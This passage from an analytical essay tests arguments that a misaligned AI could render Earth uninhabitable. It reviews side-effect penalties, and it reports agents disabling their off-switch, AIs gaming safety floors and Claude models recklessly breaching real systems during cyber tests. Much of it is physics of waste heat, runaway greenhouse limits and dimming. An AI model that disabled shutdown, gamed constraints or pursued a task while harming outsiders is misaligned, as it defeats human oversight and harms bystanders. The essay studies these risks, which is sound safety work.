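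Other critics dispute different steps. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the dangerous conclusion. Still, we hardly need a theory of promotion to see that electricity would help an AI whose goal is to run as many calculations as possible. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its present goals. This matters to whether people could correct an AI whose goal had left out the climate. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that developers would probably build AIs with self-preserving preferences anyway, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that are not.

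### Remaking the planet to suit machines

An AI with a thousand solar farms could still use another, but its computers need suitable conditions only where they are. It could put them somewhere cold, so it would have little reason to cool the whole Earth unless its machines already covered so much of the planet that no cold sites were free.

The savings from a colder planet also look small. The most efficient data centres use only about a tenth of their electricity for cooling and other overheads, so free cooling could save them no more than that. Colder computers could in principle save energy in another way, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to absolute temperature. Cooling a computer from 15 °C to −23 °C would lower that minimum by about 13%. But present chips use far more energy than the minimum, so it does not limit them.

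A cold planet would also be worse at getting rid of heat. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and a surface at −23 °C radiates about 43% less than one at 15 °C. The more computers an AI ran on Earth, the more sunlight it would have to block to keep the planet cold. Seeking energy therefore conflicts with seeking cold, and an AI that wanted a great deal of computing on Earth might well accept a hotter planet.

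The case for removing oxygen to prevent corrosion is weaker still, because an AI could paint the metal or seal it in nitrogen, as Microsoft did with its underwater servers. Deliberate redesign of the planet is the hardest to defend of the motives Tallinn might appeal to, though a great deal of industry could still wreck the climate without any such plan.

### When a goal leaves something out

People often avoid doing harm when it is easy to avoid. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general explanation of why an AI might not, if its goal omits something people value. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better, but a shared limit prevents all of them from being high at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The AI's score covers only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps changing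 the world until that score is as high as it can make it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the score ends at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the score, so the process would not yet have settled.

Suppose an AI can divide ten units of some resource, such as land, between output and habitability. Output starts with three units and habitability with seven, and people need at least four units of habitability to survive. The AI's score counts only output and rises by one for each unit it moves there, so it moves all seven, leaving ten units for output and none for habitability. Eliminating habitability is never its aim, and it would make the same choices if nobody lived there.

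If the designers add a rule that habitability must not fall below four, the AI's best score is six, and people survive. But the AI lowers habitability to exactly four, which leaves no margin for a bad harvest. If the designers had guessed that people needed only three units, the AI would have gone down to three and everyone would have died. The rule also reduces the AI's output by four units, which gives the AI a reason to look for a way round it, for example by warming the thermometers instead of the air.

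A floor also protects only the conditions it covers. Suppose people need food and fresh water, both drawn from the same ten units, and the designers set a floor of two units for food but forget water. The AI ends with eight units of output, two of food and no water. Critch and Krueger stress that people need every one of a long list of conditions. Designers who protected most of them could therefore still fail completely.

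The harm can come after a period of real benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends articles or videos, in which people care about the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Say that revenue and engagement quality start at one each and the other two at seven, for a total of 16. A system that pursues only revenue and engagement quality can first bring all four to five, which raises the total to 20, and someone who checked at that point would conclude that it was working well. It then continues until revenue and engagement quality are at about seven each and the other two are at zero, which lowers the total to about 14.

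Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that an attribute reaching its minimum isn't always terrible, since the minimum might be tolerable. They prove that the loss can be made as large as one likes under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse for people. Second, at least one of the omitted attributes must be able to fall low enough, as habitability certainly can.

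Tallinn's argument depends most on the assumption that every attribute uses resources the AI could otherwise put toward its score. This is plausible for land, sunlight and fresh water, and also for temperature, because keeping the Earth cool would limit how much energy the machines could use. It is much less clear for oxygen, which an AI could leave in the air without lowering its score. If nothing the AI wants competes with the oxygen, the theorem gives no reason to expect the oxygen to disappear, though some industrial process might still use it up. The result therefore supports the fear of losing farmland or a mild climate better than the fear of losing breathable air.

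The model also assumes that the AI has as much time as it needs, and in the basic version people can set the goal only once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they keep revising the goal. For this to work, the AI must not waste resources or change the world too fast for people to react. It also must not obstruct the revisions, as Omohundro's chess robot would.

If an AI has to keep every attribute that its score omits exactly as it was, any improvement in its score is a real improvement for people. This is difficult because the AI must hold constant a large set of things that nobody has listed.

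### Penalties for side effects

Several researchers have tried to get round the missing list by penalising change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the AI's reward at every step:

reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how heavily the AI is penalised for that change. An AI making an omelette has to break eggs, but the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. An AI crossing a room can walk round a vase, and the second it would save by knocking it over does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

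Their measure of distance, relative reachability, asks what the AI can no longer bring about:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) measures how easily the AI could get from x to s. It is one if the AI is already at s, zero if the AI could never reach s, and otherwise decreases with the number of steps needed. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty grows with the damage. A simpler measure, based only on whether the AI could return to the baseline, gives the full penalty for the first irreversible act and adds nothing for later ones. Once an AI with that penalty had driven one species extinct, the penalty would give it no reason to avoid further irreversible damage.

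The choice of baseline mattered just as much. Krakovna and colleagues tested different baselines in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a dish of sushi moved along a belt towards a customer. In another, a vase moved towards the end of a belt, where it would break. The last column of the table below extends their findings to a planet.

| Baseline | What the AI compares the present with | Problem | A planetary version |
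|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the AI began | It takes the sushi away so that the customer cannot eat it | It stops people from building or farming |
| Inaction | The world if the AI had never acted | It saves the vase, collects the reward, then puts the vase back to break | It ends a drought, then brings the drought back |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the AI had skipped its latest action | It passed these tests, but "doing nothing" can itself be harmful | An AI that runs the power grid treats a blackout as normal |

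Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the last problem with an AI driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the AI did nothing, so the penalty would not discourage the AI from spilling coffee in the car. They also say that exact relative reachability is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld, because it compares every pair of states.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures the AI's ability to achieve other goals. The designers supply a set of extra goals, which may be random. The penalty for an action is

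Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

where Qᵢ is how well the AI could expect to do at extra goal i from then on. The AI's reward is its ordinary reward minus λ times this sum, after dividing the sum by a scaling term. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. This matters for Tallinn's argument, since an AI that seized the world's power stations would be better able to pursue almost any goal. Relative reachability ignores such gains.

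Turner and colleagues tested the full version of the method in five gridworlds, and it avoided every side effect they tested for. It did not trap a crate in a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off-switch. It used thirty random goals by default, but as few as five were enough. The relative reachability agent passed three of the tests but disabled the switch, because avoiding shutdown does not reduce what an AI can reach. A simpler version of the method, which learned by trial and error and compared actions only one step ahead, also disabled the switch, because the shutdown came a step too late for it to detect.

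Delayed effects would be a much bigger problem on a planet. Even the planning agents in these tests looked only nine steps ahead, whereas carbon dioxide goes on warming the Earth for decades. Looking further ahead helps only if the AI gives distant effects enough weight. If it made one decision a day and discounted the future by 1% per decision, it would give harm a year away about a fortieth of the weight it gave the same harm today.

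Another problem is that both methods measure what the AI itself could still do, on the theory that this overlaps with what people want it to be able to do. A very capable AI that removed the oxygen might be able to put it back, so the loss of oxygen would add little to the penalty. The AI could not bring back the people who died, and the penalty would count that, but only as one loss among all the other things the AI could or could not bring about.

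*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) presents attainable utility preservation as a single idea that captures several earlier ones, including avoiding side effects and keeping states reachable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method so that designers can use almost any scoring function in place of the Q-values. It also adjusts the penalty weight λ while the system runs instead of fixing it beforehand, which allows formal guarantees about how often the system breaks its limits. Such a guarantee is valuable when people can repair each violation, but much less so when one violation could make the planet uninhabitable.

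### Harm in the course of a task

The agents so far have been hypothetical or confined to grids of a few squares, but there is also recent evidence from capable systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target machine. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

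In the incident that worried Anthropic most, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database. It had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet, but it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

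Anthropic judged the models reckless, meaning they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also found that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what they had done.

This is good evidence that an AI can harm outsiders without hostility, even when it has information about the harm. It weakens the assumption that a system clever enough to foresee damage would avoid it. The worst incident also included a small instrumental goal of the kind Omohundro described. The model needed a phone number to get an email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number.

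The evidence is weaker for harm in ordinary work. The models had been assigned to attack a computer, which is much closer to what they did wrong than making paper clips is to wrecking the climate. They also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of the worst incident, the model involved was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The tendency therefore seems to depend on how developers train the system.

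The incidents are weak evidence about damage on the scale of a planet. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours and needed only a computer and a connection, whereas an AI that changed the climate would need vast amounts of physical equipment, and people would probably notice it being built. The incidents also don't show a model seeking unlimited resources. The model looked for money because it needed a phone number, and nothing Anthropic reported suggests that it would have kept collecting money once it had the number.

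## How much energy use would overheat the Earth

Every machine, however efficient, eventually turns the energy it uses into waste heat. An AI that kept building power stations would therefore warm the planet even if it never burned any coal. Tallinn's fourth premise is that an environmental change could be large enough and fast enough to kill everyone. Simple arithmetic can test this premise for temperature.

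### From watts to degrees

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night and over its whole surface. That surface covers 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. It radiates nearly the same amount back into space as infrared light.

People use about 20 terawatts (2 × 10¹³ watts) of power, which produces 0.04 W/m² of waste heat when averaged over the Earth's surface. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the same figure and compares it with the 2.7 W/m² of heating from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air, which is nearly seventy times as much.

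To find out how much warming extra heat would cause, we need the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which says that a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). A planet that receives extra heat warms up until it radiates that much more. The Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 K, or 15 °C. If Q is the added heat in W/m², Balbi and Lingam's formula gives

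new temperature = 288 × (1 + Q/240)^¼

If machines released 10¹⁶ watts, 500 times what people use now, Q would be 19.6 W/m². The bracketed term would be 1.082, and its fourth root 1.020. The new temperature would be 293.7 K, so the Earth would warm by 5.7 °C.

This estimate is too low because the formula leaves out changes in the air and the planet's reflectivity. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Climate scientists usually measure these feedbacks by the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, put this warming at about 3 °C, with a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. A doubling adds about 3.7 W/m², so each extra watt per square metre warms the surface by roughly 0.8 °C.

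| Added heat | Multiple of present use | W/m² | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ W | 50 | 2 | 0.6 °C | about 1.6 °C |
| 10¹⁶ W | 500 | 20 | 5.7 °C | about 16 °C |
| 10¹⁷ W | 5,000 | 196 | 46 °C | no stable climate that people could survive |

The 16 °C estimate is much less certain than the 1.6 °C one. The likely range for climate sensitivity alone gives 8 to 24 °C, and nobody has measured how the feedbacks behave so far from today's climate. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) compared models of the Earth under a brighter Sun and found that simple ones generally predicted more warming than a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere.

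At 10¹⁵ watts, waste heat would be about as serious a problem as present climate change, harming a great many people without threatening the species. At 10¹⁶ watts, the central estimate of warming is well above the 11 or 12 °C at which, according to Sherwood and Huber, most inhabited places would become lethal. With feedbacks, 12 °C of warming takes about 15 W/m², or 8 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is about 400 times present energy use.

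Other species might suffer sooner. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid warming of about 6 °C could collapse global biodiversity, because species depend on one another. That much warming would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ watts. Plants as a group are hardier. Haqq-Misra and Wolf take an average surface temperature of 50 °C as the limit for most land plants and 65 °C for all of them, so some vegetation would still grow across a wide range of temperatures at which people would have died out.

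Even 8 × 10¹⁵ watts would probably not kill everyone directly. High mountains and the polar regions would stay cooler, and some people would have air conditioning. For lethal heat to reach everyone outdoors, the climate would have to change more drastically.

### The runaway greenhouse limit

A planet with oceans can get rid of only so much heat by becoming hotter, at least until it is hot enough to melt some rocks. The Stefan–Boltzmann law suggests no such limit, because a hotter surface radiates more heat.

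Today some infrared light from the ground escapes straight to space at wavelengths that water vapour barely absorbs. As the surface warms, more water evaporates and the air becomes opaque at these wavelengths too. Only the upper part of the weather layer can then radiate to space. The temperature there depends on how water condenses and hardly at all on the temperature of the ground, so the radiation levels off. Further surface warming adds water vapour without increasing the heat that leaves the top of the atmosphere.

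*Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) calculated this maximum as 282 W/m² for a cloudless atmosphere saturated with water. Earlier estimates were about 310 W/m². If a planet takes in more than the maximum, it keeps warming until the whole ocean has evaporated. Goldblatt and Watson say it stops warming only when the surface reaches about 1,400 K (1,100 °C) and glows at shorter wavelengths that steam lets through.

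The Earth absorbs 239.4 W/m², which leaves a margin of about 43 W/m². Over the Earth's whole surface, that margin is 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, or about 1,100 times present energy use.

Waste heat pushes the planet toward this limit more directly than carbon dioxide does. Extra carbon dioxide makes the surface hotter, but once the temperature has adjusted, the planet radiates only as much as it did before. The planet must radiate waste heat in addition to the energy it absorbs from sunlight, so waste heat brings the outgoing radiation closer to the maximum. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) considers a natural equivalent, in which starlight alone would not push a planet into a runaway, but the planet crosses the limit because tides heat it from inside.

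Subtracting 240 from 282 gives only a rough threshold, because the real atmosphere is neither cloudless nor saturated. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) used a three-dimensional model with both clouds and dry regions. Air that sinks over the subtropics is dry and lets more than 282 W/m² escape to space. The model reached a runaway when average incoming sunlight rose 10%, from 341 to 375 W/m². Since the Earth absorbs about 70% of incoming sunlight, this is roughly 24 W/m² of added heat, or 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts across the whole planet.

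That is less than the simple subtraction gives, even though dry air helps. One reason is that a warmer planet loses ice and reflects less sunlight, which reduces the margin. Clouds are another. At present they cool the Earth overall, because they reflect about 50 W/m² of sunlight and trap about 26 W/m² of heat, but in Leconte and colleagues' model they moved higher as the planet warmed and trapped more heat. With the effects of changing clouds and ice removed from the model, the runaway did not begin until sunlight exceeded about 400 W/m².

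Other models put the threshold higher. *Dependence of the onset of the runaway greenhouse effect* (2018) cites one in which the climate stayed stable up to 121% of present sunlight, an increase equivalent to about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ watts of added heat. The paper also found that the threshold rises when more of the low latitudes is dry. Models can disagree widely. *Constraints on Climate and Habitability for Earth-like Exoplanets* (Wolf, Shields and colleagues, 2017) compared two models that had simulated an Earth lit by a slightly cooler, redder star. One gave an average temperature of 21 °C and the other 62 °C.

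The threshold for runaway warming is probably between 600 and 1,300 times present energy use, and greenhouse gases would lower it. Goldblatt and colleagues calculated the margin between the heat the Earth absorbs and the most it can radiate, beyond which warming would become unstoppable. In their reference case, the margin was 24 W/m² with pre-industrial greenhouse gases, 18 W/m² with those of a high-emission 2100, and only 8 W/m² in an extreme case. An industry that also added large amounts of carbon dioxide to the air might therefore cause a runaway by using 4 × 10¹⁵ watts.

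People would die before the Earth reached any of these thresholds. In Wolf and colleagues' model, an Earth-like planet has stable climates with average temperatures up to 42 °C, then jumps to 57 °C or more. The hotter state, called a moist greenhouse, still has oceans, but almost nowhere would be cool enough for an unprotected person to survive.

The gap between the human limit and the runaway limit is important for Tallinn's argument. An AI with computers and factories on Earth would have reason to avoid a runaway, which would destroy them. It would have much less reason to stop at 8 × 10¹⁵ watts, when most of the inhabited world would be lethal to people but well-cooled machines could still work.

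### Boiling the oceans

People who discuss AI risk sometimes say that a superintelligence might "boil the oceans". Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, give the volume of the oceans as 1.386 billion cubic kilometres, which is about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water at an average of 4 °C. The energy needed is then:

- to heat the water to 100 °C: 1.4 × 10²¹ kg × 4,000 J/kg per °C × 96 °C = 5.4 × 10²⁶ joules
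- to turn it into steam: 1.4 × 10²¹ kg × 2.26 million J/kg = 3.2 × 10²⁷ joules

The total is about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. At today's rate of energy use, people would take almost six million years to produce that much heat, even if none of it escaped. An industry using 10¹⁷ watts would take about 1,200 years. If the Earth kept radiating 282 W/m², the industry would take about 1,500 years.

These figures are approximate, partly because steam from the oceans would add to the weight of the atmosphere, and the higher pressure would raise the boiling point of the remaining water. Goldblatt and Watson point out that some liquid ocean would remain until the surface reached 374 °C.

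Heating the Earth to lethal temperatures takes far less energy than boiling the oceans, because only the upper ocean has to warm. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses a figure of 4.76 × 10²³ joules for each degree of surface warming, based on climate records. Warming the surface by 12 °C would then take 5.7 × 10²⁴ joules, about 1/650 of the energy needed to boil the oceans. At 10¹⁷ watts, this would take less than two years. It could happen faster, because the climate records describe slow warming, in which heat has decades to sink into deeper water.

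The oceans could therefore boil in principle, but everyone outdoors would have died centuries before the sea noticeably shrank.

### The source of the energy

The arithmetic so far holds only if every watt used adds new heat to the Earth. Nuclear fission, fusion and fossil fuels all do this, because they release energy that would otherwise have remained stored. So does solar power that satellites collect and beam down, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the planet.

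Solar panels on the ground add little extra heat, because most of the sunlight that falls on them would have warmed the ground anyway. The electricity they produce becomes heat later and somewhere else. For this reason, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), the first part of Zhu and Zhu's work, calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for computing.

Solar panels do add some heat, because they are darker than most land and absorb some light that the ground would have reflected. Suppose a square metre of panel receives 200 watts of sunlight on average, reflects 10% of it, and turns 20% into electricity, which is 40 watts. The panel adds almost no heat over dark forest and about 20 watts over grassland that reflects 20%. Over pale desert that reflects 35%, it adds about 50 watts, which is more than the electricity it supplies. A nuclear power station would release about 120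 watts of heat to supply the same 40 watts of electricity, so solar power still adds much less heat.

Land area also limits ground solar power. Panels like these on every square metre of land, including Antarctica, would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts. This is less than the 8 × 10¹⁵ watts of new heat needed for 12 °C of warming, and people would have lost all their farmland long before the panels covered that much land.

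By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, all the coal, oil and gas in the ground contain about 6.4 × 10²³ joules, which an industry using 8 × 10¹⁵ watts would use up in two and a half years. The carbon dioxide from burning them would affect the climate far more than the heat would. The known uranium would last such an industry about eight days in today's reactors. Reactors that breed their own fuel could extend this to a few years, and uranium from seawater could extend it much further.

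Fusion has no such shortage. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, could release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. That would supply 8 × 10¹⁵ watts for about 60 million years, or boil the oceans about 4,000 times. But nobody runs a commercial fusion plant yet. Beaming the same power from space would take an array of solar panels about the size of Africa, and an AI that could build one might prefer to put its factories in orbit too.

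Waste heat is thus a danger only if the AI has fusion, advanced fission or space-based power on an immense scale and uses the energy on Earth. Tallinn does not mention this condition.

### How long growth would take

Energy use would grow 400-fold in fewer than nine doublings. It would grow 1,100-fold, reaching the simple runaway threshold, in about ten. The time needed is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time.

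| Growth in total energy use | Doubling time | Time to 400 times present use | Time to 1,100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 70 years | 600 years | 700 years |
| 2.3% a year | 30 years | 260 years | 310 years |
| 15% a year | 5 years | 43 years | 50 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 9 years | 10 years |

The physicist Tom Murphy popularised the calculation for 2.3% annual growth. His 2011 blog post, Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy*, starts from US energy use, which has grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. He chose the lower rate because it multiplies energy use by ten each century. At that rate, according to a summary by his university, UC San Diego, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

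Murphy was showing that this kind of growth cannot continue, not predicting that it would. His figure also leaves out feedbacks. With those included, lethal heat would arrive about 150 years before the date he calculated for boiling.

Nachtrieb and Smith apply the same reasoning to AI. They assume that energy demand grows by 15% a year, as AI's demand for electricity has done recently, and find that the Earth's surface would reach 100 °C in 67 years. They call this the Kelvin limit. Their equations leave out greenhouse gases and treat the surface as if it radiated directly to space, so reaching the limit takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ watts, twenty times the heat that would use up the margin in Goldblatt and colleagues' calculation. At the same growth rate, the Earth would become lethal for most people more than twenty years before the Kelvin limit. On the other hand, Nachtrieb and Smith assume that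 all the world's energy use starts growing at 15% a year now, although AI accounted for only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

These results hardly depend on the exact threshold. If the true limit were ten times higher, energy use would reach it after only 3.3 more doublings, or about a century at 2.3% a year. The growth rate matters much more, and so does whatever limits growth.

Energy use grows slowly today partly because factories and power stations need workers, and the number of workers grows slowly. If machines could mine, manufacture and build without people, this limit would disappear, and industry would double in roughly the time a set of factories and power stations took to build a copy of itself. Nobody knows how long that would be. If it took a year, an industry that started at the size of today's whole economy could reach 400 times that size in under nine years.

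The temperature would lag behind energy use because the ocean takes time to warm. If energy use doubled every year, the surface would warm by 12 °C in 12 or 13 years instead of nine, based on Zhu and Zhu's figure for heat capacity. But by then energy use would be more than ten times the level that eventually produces 12 °C of warming, so the warming would keep accelerating unless somebody turned the machines off.

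Fast growth would also leave little time to respond. At 50 times present energy use, waste heat would be about as serious as climate change is now. Reaching 400 times would take three more doublings. People would have about 90 years to notice and react if energy use grew 2.3% a year, but only three years if it doubled every year.

However, reaching 8 × 10¹⁵ watts would require building the equivalent of about 2.7 million large nuclear reactors, each releasing about 3 gigawatts of heat. Fewer than 500 reactors operate today. Exponential growth usually slows when something runs short, such as copper, cooling water or suitable sites. The Earth's heat balance would not stop a self-replicating industry before it harmed people, but a shortage or some other limit might.

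### Present data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, as reported in Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The 2025 figure is 1.7% of the world's electricity use, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours.

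An energy use of 485 terawatt-hours a year is an average of 55 gigawatts. Spread over the Earth's surface, this is 0.0001 W/m², which would eventually warm the surface by about one ten-thousandth of a degree. Including the heat that power stations lose while generating the electricity might double or triple these figures. The carbon dioxide from those power stations causes much more warming, but that is a separate problem and has a different remedy.

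Demand is growing quickly from this small base. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, electricity demand from data centres rose by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity demand as a whole. Demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, according to an IEA figure reported by Enlit, an energy-industry publication.

Data centres' electricity use would have to double about 17 times to go from 55 gigawatts to 8 × 10¹⁵ watts. That would take about 76 years at 17% growth a year, or about 29 years at 50%. These are not forecasts. After 15 years at 50%, data centres would be using more electricity than the whole world does now, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that bottlenecks are making the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. We can infer almost nothing from present data centres about whether AI will one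 day overheat the planet, because that depends on whether the growth continues through many more doublings.

### The "tenth planetary boundary"

Zhu and Zhu's forecast is far more alarming. They expect the world to cross a critical threshold within 6.5 years, and say uncontrolled growth in AI could shorten this to four or five. They want to add AI and its waste heat to the nine planetary boundaries that environmental scientists have proposed. These are limits on such things as climate change and species loss, beyond which the Earth may stop being a safe home for civilisation.

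The calculation assumes that the world is 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming and that 1.5 °C is a tipping point. At 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree, the remaining 0.3 °C would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently takes in 1.36 W/m² more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, it would reach 1.5 °C in 6.5 years.

The arithmetic is correct, but the yearly gain is almost entirely sunlight. The Earth is retaining more of the Sun's heat because greenhouse gases have increased and there is less pollution to reflect light. Zhu and Zhu nevertheless call the whole imbalance "un-emitted waste heat", and their main equation labels the part without AI as human waste heat. Heat from all human energy use is 0.04 W/m², about 3% of the imbalance. Heat from data centres is 0.008% of the imbalance. If every data centre shut down tomorrow and nothing else changed, the loss of their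 heat would delay the forecast breach by less than five hours.

Zhu and Zhu say that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance and that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor", which undermines their faster scenario. To use up the budget in five years instead of 6.5, AI would have to add an average of about 200 terawatts from the first day. That is ten times the power humanity uses for everything and more than 3,000 times what data centres use.

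The figure of 6.5 years is doubtful even as a forecast of ordinary climate change, because it implies warming of almost 0.5 °C per decade and the recent rate has been nearer 0.3 °C. Reaching 1.5 °C would also not cause the sudden "ecosystemic collapse" that Zhu and Zhu predict. Governments chose 1.5 °C as a target because harm and the risk of tipping points increase with warming, and the average for 2024 was already above it. Warming of 1.5 °C is a serious problem, but Sherwood and Huber estimate that it would take 12 °C to make the places where most people live uninhabitable.

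In the first part of their work, they also claim that the Earth already radiates heat at close to its maximum rate. By Goldblatt and colleagues' figures, the planet radiates about 239 W/m² and could radiate 282, so waste heat could grow to a thousand times today's level before the planet reaches that maximum.

The same confusion affects Zhu and Zhu's remedy. They hope that AI will make the economy so efficient that the imbalance falls to zero and then reverses. But eliminating all human waste heat would reduce the imbalance by only 3%, extending the 6.5 years to 6.7. Nearly all of the benefit would have to come from their other proposal, using AI to reduce the greenhouse effect.

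## Changes to sunlight and the atmosphere

Waste heat is only one way an AI might make the Earth uninhabitable. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* also mentions capturing all the Sun's energy and cooling the Earth "close to absolute zero" for efficient computing. Other writers imagine air without oxygen. These changes differ enormously in how much an AI would have to build or burn, so it helps to compare how much industry would have to grow from its present size to cause each one within a few decades.

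### Solar panels on the ground

About 185 W/m² of sunlight reaches the ground on average, and a panel that turns 20% of it into electricity supplies 37 W/m². To get 10¹⁵ watts, 50 times humanity's present energy use, an AI would need 27 million square kilometres of panels. That is nearly a fifth of all land and more than all current cropland.

The expansion of solar power could begin without using any farmland. Panels covering the whole Sahara, which is sunnier than average, would supply almost 25 times present energy use. But once energy use reached 10¹⁵ watts, it would have to double only two and a half more times for the panels to cover every continent.

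### Collectors in space

The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI could collect an immense amount of energy in space without taking any of the Earth's share, though its collectors might still affect the Earth. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) calculates the effects of surrounding the Sun with solar panels. Panels beyond the Earth's orbit would not shade the planet, but they would heat up and radiate some of that heat back inwards. A complete sphere of them would warm the Earth by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

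A partial sphere of solar panels at about twice the Earth's distance from the Sun could capture 4% of the Sun's power while warming the Earth by less than 3 °C. This would supply nearly 800 billion times as much energy as humanity now uses, though building the panels would take almost twice the Moon's mass in silicon. An AI could therefore collect far more energy than is available on Earth and still leave the climate tolerable, if it placed its panels at a suitable distance from the Sun.

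Solar panels inside the Earth's orbit would intercept some of the sunlight headed for the Earth. If the AI used the energy there, its machines would give it off again as infrared. The Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but more of it would be infrared, which plants cannot use to grow.

Panels near the Earth would shade it much more efficiently. An array of 13 million square kilometres, a little smaller than Antarctica, would block 10% of the planet's sunlight if it always stayed between the Earth and the Sun. But an AI that wanted the panels only for electricity would have little reason to keep them there. A satellite in geostationary orbit, the usual choice in designs for solar power stations in space, casts its shadow on the Earth for at most 70 minutes a day, and on most days not at all.

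### How much dimming would end harvests

Research on nuclear winter gives some idea of how much loss of sunlight people could withstand. Soot from burning cities would block sunlight, and *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* explains that the resulting cold and drought would reduce harvests in both hemispheres. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled six wars that would put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper air.

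Five million tonnes of soot from a nuclear war would block less than a tenth of the sunlight at the ground and cool the world by about 1.3 °C. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that maize production would fall by 7%. At its peak, the effect of 150 million tonnes would be to block more than half the sunlight, and maize production would fall by 80%. Xia and colleagues estimate that more than five billion people could die after a war that produced that much soot, mostly of hunger.

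Soot settles, and Shi and colleagues expect maize to recover within 7 to 12 years. An array of panels could stay up indefinitely, so a smaller loss of light could eventually do as much harm. In some climate models, the oceans freeze all the way to the equator if sunlight stays 6 to 9% weaker than it is now. A permanent loss of 10% would probably end outdoor farming almost everywhere, though the cold would take years to build up.

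Some people might survive even that. *Nonindustrial pretreatment and enzymes can yield sufficient calories from lignocellulosic biomass* proposes turning inedible plant fibre into food once the world's food stocks ran out, which would take a few months. Such plans assume that people can still organise themselves and use their equipment. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* lists the state of industry and trade after the catastrophe among its main uncertainties. An AI that had taken over the factories would make both much worse.

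### Removing the oxygen

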